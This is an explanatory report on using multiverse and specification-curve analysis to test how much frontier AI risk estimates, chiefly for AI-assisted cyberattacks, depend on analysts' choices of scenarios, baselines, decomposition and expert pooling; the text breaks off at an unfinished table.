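# Multiverse and specification-curve analysis of frontier AI risk estimates

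## What a multiverse analysis does and why AI risk estimates invite one

A multiverse analysis measures how far a numerical result depends on choices that the analyst could reasonably have made differently. The analyst lists the defensible options for each choice, runs the calculation for every combination, called a specification, and reports all the results. A specification curve is a chart of these results in order of size, with the choices behind each one marked below it. Statisticians and social scientists developed both tools in the 2010s, after many published findings in psychology failed to hold up when other researchers repeated the studies. The tools also suit numerical estimates of catastrophic risk from frontier AI systems, the most capable general-purpose models, because these estimates also rest on a long series of choices, and usually on far less data than a psychology experiment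 supplies.

### Building a risk estimate

Safety standards treat risk as a combination of how severe a harm would be and how likely it is, as Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, explain. For deliberate misuse of an AI system, a simple way to combine the two is to start from the number of attempts. The analyst draws up a list of scenarios, or routes to harm, multiplies three quantities for each scenario, and adds up the products:

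R = Σ (f × p × h)

Here R is the risk estimate, f is the number of attempts per year in a scenario, p is the probability that an attempt succeeds, and h is the harm that a success causes. If h is an amount of money or a number of deaths, R is an expected loss per year. Often the analyst instead wants to know how frequently a harm of some stated size will occur, so h becomes the probability that a success does damage on that scale, and R is a frequency. The analyst then compares R with a risk limit, which R must stay below for development or deployment to go ahead.

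In an invented example, a developer wants to know how often its new model will lead to a cyberattack that does at least $1 billion of damage, beyond the attacks that would happen anyway. Its limit is 0.002 such attacks a year, or one every 500 years. In the first scenario, criminals attack the operator of an electricity grid. With the model's help they make 20 attempts a year, 1% of attempts succeed, and 2% of successes do at least $1 billion of damage, which gives 20 × 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.004 such attacks a year. Without the model they would make 15 attempts, which gives 0.003, so the model adds 0.001. In the second scenario, attackers slip malicious code into a widely used software product. With the model's help they make 5 attempts a year, 4% succeed, and 3% of successes reach $1 billion, which gives 0.006 a year. Without the model 2% would succeed, which gives 0.003, so the model adds 0.003.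 Together the two scenarios add 0.004 a year, twice the limit.

A second analyst might disagree on two points. They might think the software scenario is too speculative to count. They might also reject the baseline, the world without the new model, because attackers who lacked this model would use AI models already on the market. Suppose that with those models, attackers would make 18 attempts a year on the grid and succeed in 3% of attempts on the software. Two choices with two options each give four results.

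| Added attacks per year | Scenarios counted | Attackers' tools in the baseline | Limit of 0.002 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0004 | Grid only | Existing AI models | Under |
| 0.0010 | Grid only | No AI | Under |
| 0.0019 | Grid and software | Existing AI models | Under |
| 0.0040 | Grid and software | No AI | Over |

This is a multiverse of four specifications, and the table is a specification curve in its simplest form. The highest result is ten times the lowest, even though all the arithmetic is correct.

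Real estimates involve many more choices. Ziosi and colleagues describe one framework in which the analyst selects representative scenarios, splits each into a sequence of events, sets a baseline without AI, uses benchmark scores as proxies for some quantities, and combines everything statistically. The research organisation SaferAI has built nine models of cyberattack this way. Each step leaves room for judgement, and analysts have little settled practice to guide them. Most frontier developers still base decisions on capability thresholds, which concern what a model can do rather than how much harm to expect. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI accepts risk estimates as scores, matrices or probability distributions and asks for a safety margin, but specific guidance on presenting the estimates is lacking.

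### Forking paths

Statisticians call the range of defensible choices open to an analyst "researcher degrees of freedom"; for risk estimates, "modelling freedom" is a plainer term. Short et al. (2026) observe that these choices are often methodologically sound but seldom rest on strong theory. The result can therefore influence even an honest analyst's choices.

*The garden of forking paths* (Gelman and Loken, 2013) explains how by distinguishing four ways of arriving at a statistical test. A researcher may have only one test available, may pick one from a menu before seeing the data, or may run many and report the best, which critics call fishing. In the fourth case, which Gelman and Loken think is common, the researcher runs a single test but chooses its details after seeing the data, and would have chosen others had the data looked different. They write this as T(y; φ(y)), where T is the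 test, y the data, and φ the set of analytic choices, which itself depends on y. Such a researcher can truthfully report having run one analysis. The p-value, the probability of a result at least this extreme if there were no real effect, is still misleading, because its calculation assumes that the researcher would have run the same test whatever the data showed.

Their example is an imaginary study of whether Democrats do better at a mathematics problem when it concerns health care, and Republicans when it concerns the military. The theory could explain a pattern found only in men, because men might be more ideological, or only in women, because women might be more sensitive to context. One scientific hypothesis therefore corresponds to many statistical ones, and the data influence which one the researcher chooses.

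The same thing can happen to a conscientious risk analyst. If the first total in the invented case is 0.004, over the limit, the analyst will naturally check the inputs again and may notice that the software scenario is rather speculative. If the total had been 0.001, the analyst would have had less reason to look.

Steegen et al. (2016) proposed running an analysis under every combination of choices, and named this multiverse analysis. They took a published study which had found that fertility in the menstrual cycle affected how religious women said they were, in opposite directions for single women and women in relationships. In the first of its two samples, of 275 women, the p-value was 0.012. To calculate it, the original researchers had to decide which days of the cycle count as fertile, how to predict the next period, and whether a woman who is "dating or involved with only one partner"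 is single. They also had to decide whether to exclude women with irregular cycles or uncertain dates. Steegen et al. drew alternative options from the same group's other papers where they could. The options made 180 combinations, of which 60 were inconsistent. Of the remaining 120, only 7 gave a statistically significant result for religiosity. Steegen et al. say such an exercise shows how robust a finding is and which choices it depends on.

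The idea has roots in older methods such as the economist Edward Leamer's extreme bounds analysis of 1983, which examined how a regression coefficient changes depending on which other variables are in the equation. *Making Uncertainty Visible* (Linde, Sun and colleagues, 2026) lists it first among eight related methods and uses "multiverse analysis" as the umbrella term for all of them. Another of the eight, vibration analysis, reports the ratio of the largest estimate to the smallest, the same measure as the spread of a risk multiverse.

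### The specification curve and the hurricane names

*Specification Curve*, a 2015 working paper by Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson, presents a similar method with three steps. The first is to identify the reasonable specifications, which are those that are consistent with the theory under test, that the analyst expects to be statistically valid, and that do not merely duplicate others. The second is to run them all and plot the estimates in order of size in an upper panel, with marks below each one in a lower panel showing the options that produced it. The third is a joint statistical test of whether the whole curve differs from what one would expect if there were no effect.

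Their main example was a 2014 study by Kiju Jung and colleagues, which reported that hurricanes with feminine names kill more people than those with masculine names, supposedly because people take feminine-named storms less seriously and prepare less. The journal that published the study also published four critical letters, each with its own preferred analysis. Jung and colleagues had left out the two deadliest storms, Katrina (1,833 deaths) and Audrey (416), and analysed the remaining 92.

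Liu, Kale and colleagues (2020) later rebuilt the analysis for their paper *Boba*, using software of the same name, and counted seven decisions, which Simonsohn and his co-authors had grouped under five headings. An analyst can leave out from zero to two of the deadliest storms and from zero to three of the most destructive. Femininity can be a rating from 1 to 11 or a male/female label. There are two regression models, two ways to enter the damage (in dollars or as a logarithm), six versions of the prediction and three sets of control variables. These options give 3 × 4 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 6 × 3 = 1,728 specifications, the published total.

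In a supplement to the final version of *Specification curve analysis* (2020), Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson give a reason for each option they included and for some they left out. They considered a regression model designed for data with many zeros but left it out, partly because only about 10% of the storms had caused no deaths. They also thought it sensible to include tropical storms and hurricanes elsewhere in the world, but did not, because most researchers cannot extend their data so easily. The 1,728 specifications are therefore a selection from a larger set.

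The estimates ran from one death fewer to twelve more for a hurricane with a feminine name, with a median of 1.63 more. Of the 1,728 results, 1,704 had the sign that the original researchers predicted, but only 37 were statistically significant, and changing almost any one of the original choices removed the significance. The lower panel of the curve showed that a negative estimate required an unusual combination of options, so a critic who reported one would have been as selective as the original researchers.

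For the joint test, Simonsohn and colleagues shuffled the names among the storms 500 times, which breaks any link between name and deaths but leaves the rest of the data intact. They ran all 1,728 specifications on each shuffled dataset. In 425 of the 500, at least 37 specifications were significant, which gives a p-value of 0.85. Even if names had no effect, there would usually be at least as many significant results as the 37 in the real data. The 1,704 results of the same sign also prove little, because the specifications share most of their data and their estimates tend to move together.

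The rebuilt version added a check of how well each model fitted the data. Liu and colleagues found that almost all of the largest estimates came from models that fitted poorly. Some of these models could not predict fewer than three deaths for any storm, though many storms in the data killed fewer than three people.

### Three neighbouring methods

The most common way to express uncertainty in a risk estimate is Monte Carlo simulation. The analyst replaces each uncertain input with a range of values, draws from the ranges at random thousands of times, and obtains a distribution of results. In the invented case, the success rate for attacks on software might vary between 1% and 10%. However, the simulation uses only one specification. If the model contains only the grid scenario, more draws will not add the other scenario, and the resulting interval can be narrow and entirely on the wrong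 side of the limit.

Saraceno and Calcagnì (2026), in *Towards a Geometric Characterization of Multiverse Analysis*, keep the two kinds of uncertainty apart by giving each specification its own probability distribution and measuring the distances between the distributions. In one of their simulated examples, with eight specifications and a true value of −0.45, the estimates lay between about −0.45 and −0.43 when the model allowed for a curved relationship, and near −0.60 when it assumed a straight line. Switching to another formula for the standard error changed the width of the intervals but not the estimates. An analyst could in principle include the choices in a Monte Carlo simulation, for example by drawing at random which scenarios to count. That would require a probability for each option, and there may be no good basis for one where the options reflect a disagreement about method.

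In one-at-a-time sensitivity analysis, the analyst fixes a reference specification, changes one decision, notes the result, and changes the decision back before trying the next. This would take only 16 runs for the hurricane study instead of 1,728, but it misses what happens when two choices change together. Starting from the 0.0040 in the invented case, dropping the software scenario gives 0.0010 and changing the baseline gives 0.0019, so the analysis never produces the lowest result, 0.0004. Combinations also mattered in the hurricane data, where Liu and colleagues could not trace the large estimates to any single decision. One group of these estimates came from specifications that combined damage in dollars, a linear model and no exclusion of outliers.

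In a many-analyst study, several teams receive the same data and the same question and work independently, much as separate teams of engineers once assessed the same ammonia plant. This shows what choices competent people make, including some that no single analyst would have thought to list. But each team contributes only one or a few analyses, and teams differ in many respects at once, so it is hard to tell which choice caused which difference in the results. The teams may also be answering different questions. Rohrer, Hullman and Gelman, in *What's a multiverse good for anyway?*, point to a reanalysis of one such study in which much of the variation disappeared once it included only analyses that plausibly aimed at the same quantity. The two approaches can also be combined, and *Crowdsourcing Multiverse Analyses* (2025) is a tutorial on conducting a multiverse analysis with the help of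 a crowd.

### From testing a hypothesis to estimating a rare event

Most published examples test whether an effect exists, whereas a risk estimate concerns the size of a risk, so the method needs some adjustment. There is at least one precedent, a multiverse analysis of excess deaths that varied the baseline period and the projection window, which Saraceno and Calcagnì cite among the applications. They also require every specification to estimate the same quantity, or comparable ones. Otherwise, some of the spread in results comes from differences in what is being estimated. The two baselines in the invented case come close to breaking this rule. Subtracting a world without AI measures what AI assistance adds, while subtracting a world with existing models measures what this particular release adds. An analyst has to settle which of these the limit refers to before treating both as options.

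The third step of specification-curve analysis, the joint test, mostly does not apply to AI risk estimates, because nobody wants to reject a null hypothesis of zero risk and there is no column of names to shuffle. The share of results under the limit depends on how many options the analyst happened to list for each choice. Adding a third baseline that resembles the second would change that share without adding any knowledge about the world. Three results out of four under the limit therefore do not show that the system is probably safe. Rohrer and colleagues warn against reading the share as a probability, which an earlier survey of multiverse charts called the "illusion of probability". It is safer to read each result as one that a competent analyst could have reported, though this holds only if every specification in the set is defensible.

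In the hurricane study, the data helped Liu and colleagues judge the options, because they could compare each model's predictions with recorded deaths and grow suspicious of models that fitted badly. A catastrophe that has never happened provides no outcomes to compare with the total risk estimate, though some steps in the estimate may have data of their own. The analyst must therefore defend the options mainly by argument, preferably before seeing the results. Linde and colleagues note that selecting the options is itself a further degree of freedom, and they recommend registering the selection in advance.

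Multiplication makes the spread larger than readers of psychology papers might expect. If each of a scenario's five steps has two defensible options that differ by a factor of three, the highest and lowest results differ by a factor of 3⁵, or 243. Risk analysts therefore usually describe the spread in orders of magnitude, and a specification curve for risk needs a logarithmic scale.

Comparing the estimate with a limit also changes the incentive. A psychologist under pressure to publish wants an effect large enough to be significant, whereas a developer that wants to release a model has reason to prefer a low estimate and only needs it to fall below a known limit. The limit also gives the analysis a clearer purpose, which is to find the choices that move the estimate across it. In the invented example, the estimate exceeds the limit of 0.002 only if the analyst counts both scenarios and uses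 the baseline without AI.

Expert judgement supplies most of the inputs to AI risk estimates. This is probably the largest departure from the original setting, the fertility study, where all 120 datasets came from the same women's answers. Ziosi and colleagues note that historical data are sparse or absent for improbable but severe AI risks, and that asking experts may be necessary, though the limits of doing so for frontier AI remain underexplored. A multiverse analysis can vary which experts to include and how to combine their answers, but it cannot correct an error they all share. If every expert put the chance of a successful attack ten times too low in every scenario, with and without the new model, all four results in the table would be ten times too low, and the spread between them would still be a factor of ten.

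## Stating the quantity, the scenarios and the baseline

Before listing any options, an analyst has to write down what the estimate measures: which harm, how large, over what period, from which system and in what unit. This comes first because specifications that measure different things do not belong on one curve. The scenarios and the baseline come next, and these were the two choices that moved the invented estimate across its limit.

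### Writing down the quantity

A risk estimate depends on how large a harm must be to count. In September 2025, California's legislature passed SB 53, a bill on frontier AI. The bill counts a risk as catastrophic if a "single incident" could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do over $1 billion of damage to property, as the newsletter *AISN 63 California's SB 53 Passes the Legislature* reports. An earlier draft set the number of people at more than 100, according to a California Assembly analysis. An estimate for one draft would not have applied to the other, because incidents that harm between 51 and 100 people count only under the later wording.

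The words "single incident" matter as much. Ten thousand thefts of $100,000 each do $1 billion of damage in total, but no single theft comes close to that. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) notes in *Estimating Global Yearly Cybercrime Damage Costs* that developers' safety frameworks typically concern large discrete events, whereas the harm from cybercrime is cumulative. Expected loss doesn't distinguish between the two. An attack that does $1 billion of damage once in 500 years costs an average of $2 million a year, the same as a routine fraud that takes $2 million every year, but only the attack is relevant to a limit for billion-dollar attacks.

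Frequency and probability also differ more as events become common. If events occur independently and at a steady rate of f a year, the probability of at least one in a year is 1 − e^(−f). When f is 0.002, the probability is almost the same as f, but when f is 2, the probability is 0.86. The total risk that a limit allows also depends on how many units it covers. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) converts the US aviation limit for failures that would prevent a safe landing, one per billion flight hours, into one per 114,155 aircraft-years. With 10,000 aircraft in the air at any moment, that allows one such failure about every 11 years. A limit for each AI model likewise allows more total harm as the number of models grows.

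The statement must also specify the system. *CENTRY* (2026), a proposal for estimating AI risk continually, treats harm as resulting from the combination of data, models, hardware and deployment context, so one model can carry different risks in different settings. Safety standards separate inherent risk, before safeguards, from residual risk, after them. Ziosi and colleagues add that analysts have little guidance on where a system ends when other companies adapt it or build it into their own products. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) assume that attackers have full use of a model's dangerous capabilities because they have either bypassed its safeguards or modified a model that anyone can download. Their estimates therefore measure a different quantity from those of a developer that assumes its safeguards will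 hold.

In the invented case, the developer's full statement might be "the expected number of cyber incidents in the twelve months after release that each do at least $1 billion of direct economic damage anywhere in the world, with the released safeguards in place, beyond those that would happen anyway." The words "would happen anyway" still leave room for disagreement, because they don't specify what attackers would use instead.

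### Six steps and their forks

The most explicit procedure for producing such a number comes from SaferAI, which published both papers by Murray and colleagues in December 2025. The procedure has six steps, and a competent analyst could choose differently at each one.

| Step | What the analyst does | Where it forks |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scenarios | Selects representative routes to harm | Which attackers, targets and methods to keep |
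| 2. Risk model | Splits each scenario into attackers, attempts, steps of the attack and damage | How finely to split |
| 3. Baseline | Estimates each quantity for attackers without AI | Which world to compare with, and which records to trust |
| 4. Indicators | Selects measurements of what the AI system can do | Benchmarks, trials with human users, adversarial testing or incident reports |
| 5. Uplift | Asks how each quantity changes at a given level of AI capability | Human experts or language models playing experts |
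| 6. Aggregation | Combines the answers into a distribution of yearly damage | How to pool experts, and which quantities to treat as independent |

Murray and colleagues write of "forks in the road" and give reasons for the branch they took. They mostly took only one, so their work provides close to a single specification for each scenario.

Such a choice can matter a great deal at the fourth step. In the cyber report, Murray and colleagues examined more than twenty benchmarks and kept two, each with 40 tasks: Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, and BountyBench, a set of real software vulnerabilities. They rejected most of the others because the questions were multiple-choice or a language model did the scoring. Neither benchmark tests social engineering (manipulating people into giving away money or access), although the report's simplest scenario depends on it. An analyst who instead relied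 on a trial of people attempting social engineering with and without AI might estimate a quite different uplift.

### Which scenarios to count

SaferAI describes a scenario by its actor, target and vector (method of attack). The illustrative lists in the methodology paper give 560 combinations, which matches five levels of attacker, from hobbyists to the most capable states, multiplied by sixteen critical infrastructure sectors and seven types of attack.

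For the cyber report, Murray and colleagues merged the sectors into four groups and replaced the types of attack with fuller sequences, because a type such as phishing is only one step of an attack. They favoured combinations that had been common in the past and dropped unrealistic ones, such as hobbyists attacking critical infrastructure. They also dropped near-duplicates and scenarios in which they expected AI to make a negligible difference. Four cybersecurity experts helped refine the list over several rounds, leaving nine scenarios. These range in difficulty from hobbyists defrauding companies by email to a state stealing secrets with malware that keeps changing its form. Two pairs of scenarios differ mainly in the size of the target, to test whether AI lets the same attackers take on larger and better-defended organisations.

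Murray and colleagues admit that this selection favours historically common scenarios. Experts suggested that AI might bring new combinations, such as an AI agent attacking autonomous vehicles with a self-spreading program. Murray and colleagues justify leaving these out by arguing that novel attacks would probably be a small part of the risk over the following 12 months. That argument applies only to those 12 months, so anyone who reuses the nine scenarios at the end of 2026 would have to justify the omission again.

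Developers explain less. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that nine of 12 developers monitored between two and four areas of risk, and that most gave no reason for choosing them. Only Meta and xAI published concrete threat scenarios or causal pathways, and none published probability or severity scores.

As long as no attack is counted under two scenarios, adding a scenario to the list raises the total risk or leaves it unchanged, because each scenario contributes f × p × h and none of these factors can be negative. If the inputs are right, the total from an incomplete list is therefore a minimum. A total that already exceeds the limit will still exceed it after the missing scenarios are added, but a total below the limit may rise above it.

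Marginal risk is a difference, so it can be negative. GovAI notes that AI also strengthens defenders and that its net effect on cybercrime could be beneficial. Including a scenario in which the model prevents more attacks than it enables would lower the total marginal risk.

A developer might instead scale up from a few representative scenarios. Murray and colleagues wanted a single total to compare with a limit, but found that credible estimates needed so much detail that they had to give up breadth. They suggest working out how each modelled scenario relates to the broader category it represents, and translating the limit to match. This requires an assumption about how much of the risk the modelled scenarios cover. Scenarios that together add 0.0005 attacks a year imply a total of 0.001 if they cover half of the risk and 0.005 if they cover a tenth. If several values for that share are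 defensible, they belong in the multiverse like any other choice. Past incidents can help to estimate the share, but only for kinds of attack that have already happened.

SaferAI's selection rules would distort the scaling in both directions. Preferring familiar attacks may leave out much of the novel harm. Excluding scenarios in which AI was unlikely to help would exaggerate what AI adds, because the proportional increase from the remaining nine would be applied to all cybercrime.

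### Scenarios that nobody has listed

Some scenarios are missing from every list because nobody has thought of them. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, divide catastrophes into those that have happened, those that people have imagined and those that only God knows. They worry about the Lucretius problem, Nassim Taleb's term for the belief that nothing worse than the worst past event can occur. They propose writing detailed stories of disasters and having other people put numbers on them.

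The precedent for dark speculation is an exercise that the US Terrorism Risk Insurance Program sets for insurers. In one version, the program asked insurers to estimate their losses from a car bomb spreading radioactive caesium in Atlanta, and specified the street corner, the weight of explosive and the wind direction. In dark speculation, an agency writes a similarly detailed scenario about AI, and a separate group of underwriters estimates its probability and the damage. The agency adds these figures to its running estimate, publishes everything and writes the next scenario.

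Carpenter and colleagues also derive the error in the expected loss when an analyst doesn't speculate. It is (π − 1) × λ × ξ, where λ is the yearly frequency of the imagined catastrophes, ξ is their average loss, and π is the share of this risk that the analyst would have noticed anyway. If λ is 0.001, ξ is $10 billion and π is 0.3, the analyst underestimates the expected loss of $10 million a year by $7 million.

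However, the formula measures the shortfall against the estimate that speculation would have produced, which may itself be wrong, and underwriters have no real catastrophe to check it against. Carpenter and colleagues allow for random errors, which widen the uncertainty without shifting the average, but a shared bias would shift it. They discuss "hyperanxiety", in which people greatly overestimate how likely or how damaging a frightening event would be. They also acknowledge the opposite danger, that an analyst who has speculated at length becomes overconfident and underrates what nobody has yet imagined.

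In a multiverse analysis, dark speculation is most useful for lengthening the list of scenarios before anyone calculates a result. The gain over casual foresight probably shrinks with each round, but two careful teams could still stop after different numbers of rounds.

### Three baselines

An analyst can report total risk, or subtract from it the risk in a world without AI or in a world where attackers can already use rival models. In one scenario, a criminal attack on a payment system does at least $1 billion of damage. Suppose such attacks will occur 0.001 times a year after a new model is released. The rate would be 0.0002 without any AI, and 0.0009 with rival models but not the new one.

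| What the analyst subtracts | Baseline | Reported risk per year |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0.0010 |
| A world without AI | 0.0002 | 0.0008 |
| A world with rival models | 0.0009 | 0.0001 |

The highest result is ten times the lowest, although all three use the same forecast of attacks. If the limit were between 0.0001 and 0.0008, the model would pass under the last baseline and fail under the other two. In the earlier case with the grid and the software, subtracting nothing would have given 0.010, five times the limit, instead of 0.0040 or 0.0019.

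A large baseline also makes an error in the total matter more. If the total is 0.0011, 10% higher than the analyst's estimate of 0.001, the added risk relative to a world with rival models doubles from 0.0001 to 0.0002, while the added risk relative to a world without AI rises only from 0.0008 to 0.0009.

One advantage of subtracting no baseline is that it gives total risk, which is what people are exposed to. Total risk also suits loss of control, in which an AI system escapes human direction, because, as Murray and colleagues observe, that risk has no earlier level to subtract. For cybercrime or terrorism, though, it counts attacks that would have happened without AI as risk from the model. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, therefore usually prefer marginal risk where AI worsens an existing danger. They want the increase measured in absolute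 terms, because a 5% rise in heart attack deaths is far worse than a 5% rise in shark attack deaths.

A post on the forum LessWrong, *marginal risk is bs*, objects that the concept of marginal risk justifies unacceptable risk-taking. The discussion there is partly about how far marginal and total risk can differ. With three to ten frontier developers, each developer's marginal risk is roughly a third to a tenth of the total if the risks are small and similar, because small risks add up. The gap can be much wider when the risks are large. If three developers each had an independent 80% chance of causing the same catastrophe, the total risk would be 99.2%, and removing one developer would reduce it only to 96%. Each could truthfully report a marginal risk of 3.2 percentage points, about 1/31 of the total.

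A baseline of a world without AI does not change as new models are released. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* warns that if developers compare each model with the riskiest ones already available, every model may look safe while the cumulative risk becomes unacceptable. In the payment-system example, if the risk started at 0.0002 and eight successive releases each added 0.0001, the total would reach 0.001, five times the starting level, even though no single release would have shown an increase of more than 0.0001.

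SaferAI uses this baseline, and its work shows how difficult such a world is to reconstruct. Murray and colleagues draw on incident statistics that are mostly two to three years old, from before attackers used AI widely. They define the baseline as a world in which any AI available to attackers could not solve even the easiest benchmark task in the study. They note in support that GPT-4o solved only 12.5% of Cybench in May 2024, but that is five of the 40 tasks, so the world behind the data was only approximately free of useful AI. To check the numbers, SaferAI secretly altered three of the 12 probabilities it sent to an expert reviewer, who challenged all three. This is encouraging, though it involved only one person. The gap between the data and the present will also widen each year. Moreover, a model's marginal risk over a world without AI includes harm that earlier models had already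 made possible, so a developer cannot tell from it what withholding the new model would achieve.

Comparison with rival models does address that decision. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) argues that a downloadable model adds little risk if it only offers what is already cheap and accessible elsewhere. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found that at least six of the 13 organisations with safety frameworks referred to this kind of comparison, explicitly or implicitly. Anthropic and OpenAI argued that if a rival had passed a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards, relaxing their own would add little to overall risk.

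Williams and colleagues doubt that developers can verify this, because they often struggle to assess even their own models. For misuse, the argument also requires that attackers know about the rival model, can switch to it easily and gain nothing from using both. Outside misuse, the comparison may barely lower the estimate of marginal risk, because a rival's model reduces that risk only to the extent that it is a substitute. If two models each have a 1% chance of escaping control, adding the second roughly doubles the total risk, so its marginal risk is still almost 1%.

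Incentives are also a problem. Koessler and colleagues fear that each company would behave recklessly partly because it expected its competitors to. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls judging each open release against the previous one "a slippery slope".

According to a later California Assembly analysis, California's bill excludes information that is publicly available in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model. This settles part of the question, since a developer could point to a textbook or a website but not to a rival's chatbot.

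Other limits do not specify which world to compare with, so competent analysts could read them in different ways. Each reading can enter the multiverse as long as the chart marks which results depend on it. If a limit does specify a baseline, only that baseline belongs on the curve. A developer can also report more than one figure. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that Anthropic has committed to regular reports that assess both overall and marginal risk.

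### Putting a number on the baseline

Analysts who agree on which baseline scenario to subtract may still disagree about how much harm it contains. GovAI compared 27 estimates of the yearly damage from cybercrime worldwide and found that they ranged from tens of billions of dollars to tens of trillions. Some came from security vendors with a commercial reason to report large losses, and others used questionable methods. Estimates can also differ in what they cover, such as whether they include fraud that merely uses the internet. Those that cover different crimes or costs measure different quantities, so an analyst should not simply enter all 27 as options.

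GovAI made its own estimate of the annual cost of cybercrime from surveys of victims and data on security spending. It put direct losses to individuals at about $200 billion, losses and response costs for businesses at about $200 billion, and additional spending on defence at about $100 billion. The total is about $500 billion, with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. It leaves out stolen intellectual property and damage to reputations, which are harder to measure. The estimate describes cybercrime today, including any losses criminals already cause with AI, so it is closer to a baseline with existing models than to one without AI.

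If the analyst expresses AI's effect as a percentage, the remaining tenfold range in the baseline carries over to the risk estimate. A 20% increase adds $20 billion to a baseline of $100 billion, $100 billion to one of $500 billion, and $200 billion to one of $1 trillion. GovAI says the $100 billion increase would reach thresholds that some companies use. Waiting for data may not settle the estimate, because under-reporting and changing definitions of crime make the records too incomplete to show a gradual AI-driven increase directly.

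## Choosing how to break a scenario into steps and combine expert estimates

In the formula f × p × h, the probability of success, p, often takes the most work to estimate. An attack consists of several steps, and analysts rarely have records of the whole sequence, so they estimate each step separately. For many steps they must also ask several experts, whose answers can differ by a factor of ten or more. Splitting the scenario into steps is called decomposition, and combining the experts' answers is called pooling. How analysts do either can move an estimate across a limit.

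### Steps, routes and the leak term

If an attack has k steps that must all succeed, its probability of success is a product:

P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ

Each p is the probability that a step succeeds given that all the earlier ones did. In one of SaferAI's scenarios, criminals attack a small or medium-sized business with ransomware. Among other things, they have to run their own code on the victim's computers, gain administrator rights and collect confidential files. Murray and colleagues put the probabilities of these three steps at 50%, 70% and 90%, which multiply to 31.5%. They also gave ranges of 20% to 90%, 25% to 90%, and 75% to 95%. The product is 3.75% using the bottom of every range and 77%, about 20 times higher, using the top. All three estimates came with a warning that the source material was weak.

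Attackers often have several ways to achieve the same thing. If they can try all of them, and the routes succeed or fail independently, the probability that at least one works is

P = 1 − (1 − P₁) × (1 − P₂) × … × (1 − Pₖ)

Suppose that deceiving an employee gets attackers into a network 10% of the time, and exploiting a flaw in a public-facing server works 5% of the time. Attackers who try both routes would succeed 1 − 0.9 × 0.95, or 14.5%, of the time. SaferAI has a separate rule for attackers who must commit to one route. For example, a spy might send stolen data out through disguised network traffic or have an insider carry it out on a USB stick, but trying both would risk exposure. In the network example, attackers who always chose the better route would succeed 10% of the time, and attackers who chose at random would succeed 7.5% of the time. The same two estimates can therefore give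 a combined probability from 7.5% to 14.5%, depending on how the attackers behave.

When routes share a step, the rule for alternative routes overestimates the chance of success. Suppose two ways into a network each work half the time, and both lead to the same final step, which succeeds 10% of the time. Each complete route has a 5% chance, and applying the rule to those totals gives 9.75%. But the attackers get only one chance at the final step, so the correct figure is the 75% chance of getting in by either route multiplied by 10%, or 7.5%. Murray and colleagues calculate shared steps directly for this reason.

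No list of routes is complete, so risk analysts can add a "leak" term, L, for the probability of success by a route that nobody listed:

P = 1 − (1 − L) × (1 − P₁) × … × (1 − Pₖ)

A leak of 2% would raise the 14.5% in the example only to 16.2%. But if the listed routes had probabilities of 0.1% and 0.05%, the same leak would raise the total from 0.15% to 2.15%, about 14 times as much. The leak matters most when the analyst judges every listed route very unlikely to work, which is also when the estimate is most likely to fall below a limit.

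Murray and colleagues set the leak to zero to keep their first models simple, though they acknowledge that it is important and do not claim to have included every path. For steps that must all succeed, they also set to zero the equivalent term, which would allow for an attack that works even though a listed step failed. Any positive value would be partly a guess, but probably a better one than zero. An analyst could check what share of recent attacks used a route that a list from a few years earlier would have missed, and include both zero and that figure in the multiverse.

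### How finely to split a scenario

SaferAI generally splits the probability of success into many steps. Murray and colleagues argue that small steps are easier to estimate, because an expert judging a large one has to weigh many factors at once. A detailed model also shows which step is the bottleneck, and therefore where a defence would help most. Narrow steps are also easier to match to benchmarks, since most benchmarks test narrow abilities.

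The same paper gives arguments for coarse steps. A specialist may know from experience how often a state's hackers get into a certain kind of network without knowing how often each method works. If the specialist has to estimate particular methods, the estimates will leave out some that the overall judgement would have covered. Experts may also imagine different mechanisms for the same small step, so the combined numbers describe an attack none of them had in mind. Detailed models also take a lot of work. A single SaferAI model can require up to a month of part-time work from people who understand both AI and cybersecurity.

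Splitting a step often changes the result, even though the parts should multiply back to the whole. This happens because people are reluctant to give probabilities close to 0 or 1. If ten steps each have a 99% chance of success, the whole sequence succeeds 90% of the time, but an expert who cautiously answers 90% for each step implies a total of only 35%. Some forecasters call this the multiple-stage fallacy. Someone who judges a vivid story as a whole may instead overestimate its probability by overlooking how many things have to go right.

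A shortcut in SaferAI's procedure also makes the result depend on the number of steps. To save the experts' time, Murray and colleagues did not ask them how much AI would raise probabilities that were already above 85% without it. Suppose an attack stage succeeds 55% of the time without AI. If the stage were modeled as a single step, the experts would be asked about it and might estimate that AI raises the probability to 90%. If it were split into four steps of 86% each, which multiply to about the same 55%, the experts would not be asked about any of them, and the model would include no effect from AI.

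Murray and colleagues use several rules to decide when to stop splitting a scenario into steps. They keep splitting until an expert can estimate each step and the model captures the different ways AI might help. They leave out steps that are useful to the attacker but not necessary, and steps that could fail only for a reason already counted earlier. They also avoid splitting a step when data exist on how often it succeeds but not on how it succeeds. These rules still allow different models of the same attack, so an analyst could include a coarse and a fine version as separate options. Preferably, different experts would estimate each version, because experts who had already estimated the total might work backwards from it when estimating the parts.

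### Steps that succeed or fail together

The largest errors in decomposition come from multiplying the wrong probabilities. Suppose an attack has four steps, and 10% of all actors would succeed at each one. If the steps are independent, the probability of succeeding at all four is 0.1⁴, or 0.0001.

Now suppose the actors differ in skill. One in ten succeeds at each step with probability 0.7, and the other nine each succeed with probability 1/30. The average for each step is still 10%, because 0.1 × 0.7 + 0.9 × 1/30 = 0.1. But the probability of succeeding at all four steps is 0.1 × 0.7⁴ + 0.9 × (1/30)⁴, or about 0.024, and almost all of that comes from the skilled tenth.

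| How the four steps are related | Probability that all succeed | Multiple of the independent result |
|---|---|---|
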